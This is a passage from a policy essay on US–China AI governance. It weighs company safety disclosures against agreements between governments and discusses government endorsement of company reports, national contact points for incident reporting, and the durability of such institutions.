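Some people see agreement among companies as a stopgap until governments have built something of their own. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, makes a similar argument about state law. He told Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that federal cooperation with China might be slow, but that California could go first, building trust and a framework for others to extend. Companies have already done some of this, since Chinese and American developers test for many of the same dangers and their governments would not have to start by working out shared terms.

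Shared vocabulary may not be neutral, though, because many of the companies' shared categories first appeared in Western documents. *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods. But she warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Company disclosure is also only a temporary support if governments go on to build their own measures, and the Paris Call still lacked the shared risk thresholds that governments had planned at Seoul.

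A more modest position is that company disclosures can provide information for government measures. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution wants the two governments to begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including what is already public. In practice, much of that public information would come from companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system was easily achievable, but they identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap.

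The companies have asked for more than voluntary disclosure. On 23 September Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke to the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to verify each other's commitments and a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. Roytburg, like the Fudan researchers, notes that such a regime would favour a few rich developers, but neither Amodei nor Altman offered system cards as a replacement for agreements between states.

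The worry that voluntary disclosure distracts from binding rules closely resembles one raised in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Puscas records that many states insisted confidence-building measures must not replace a binding treaty, while others, including Russia, considered them worthwhile in themselves. If governments' promises can take the place of a treaty, companies' promises, which are weaker, could too. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to exempt companies from some US state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government shows how voluntary commitments could replace binding rules within a country.

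Examples between countries are harder to find. Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos helped bring the United States and China back to talks rather than giving them an excuse to stay away. There may also be no treaty for disclosures to distract from. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said "the short answer is no," partly because negotiators lack the data. Companies hold some of that data, which is a reason to treat their disclosures as input to negotiations. The record of 2026 fits this position better than the other two.

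### Combining company reports with government promises

The simplest way to combine company disclosure with measures between governments is for a government to endorse its companies' reports. This would put the state's reputation behind them, but the endorsement is useful only if the government would refuse to endorse a false report. Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 60% chance that a report is accurate, and a 90% chance that the company's government would endorse an accurate report. If the chance that it would endorse a false one is 30%, the endorsement raises the official's estimate to 82%. If that chance is 85%, the estimate rises only to 61%.

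CAISI has the best technical staff in the US government for checking such reports, and five leading developers have agreed to let it evaluate their models. But according to Asia Society, the White House removed CAISI's new director in April 2026 after four days, over previous work at Anthropic, and officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that politics would influence CAISI's endorsements. China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks that could endorse Chinese companies' reports in turn. Even a trustworthy endorsement would cover only the accuracy of the report, not what the government planned to do with the model.

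A national contact point that relays company reports looks more useful. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already have national authorities that collect facts from companies and pass them on. For AI, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. Yuyuan Tantian adds that the two governments must settle which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what happens if one side fails to report.

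In the hospital scenario, the developer could call the American contact point at hour 12, and Beijing could have a short form by hour 13, which is 17 hours before the developer's public notice. The form might state which model was involved, whether it was still running and which systems it had reached. Washington would add whether any of its agencies had taken part.

A home government that relays a developer's message could delay or edit it. It would have most reason to do so when one of its own agencies was using the agent, which is also when the other side would most want to know. The developer could instead send the same form to both governments at once and let Washington add its own statement. American officials might object to a company reporting directly to Beijing, and export rules could limit the technical details. A form with only a few agreed fields would reduce both problems.

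Governments could also agree on what each will require of its own developers. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) argues that the US–China dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Both countries could, for example, require the same few tests and a public report on the results. Each report would then be evidence of what the company had done and of whether its government was following the agreement. This would partly meet Yuyuan Tantian's demand that the United States prove its companies are subject to the same rules. But Trump has resisted new guardrails, and a rule about releases would not cover the armed forces or models that developers do not release.

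Any of these arrangements would need an institution that survives elections. The US–China channel that opened in Geneva in 2024 did not outlast the change of American administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because the channel was staffed by diplomats and White House officials who lacked the technical capacity to assess frontier models and had no authority over them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to keep a national authority, whoever is in office. The 2026 incident channel rests on statements from two presidents, and Trump's successor could drop it without breaking a treaty.
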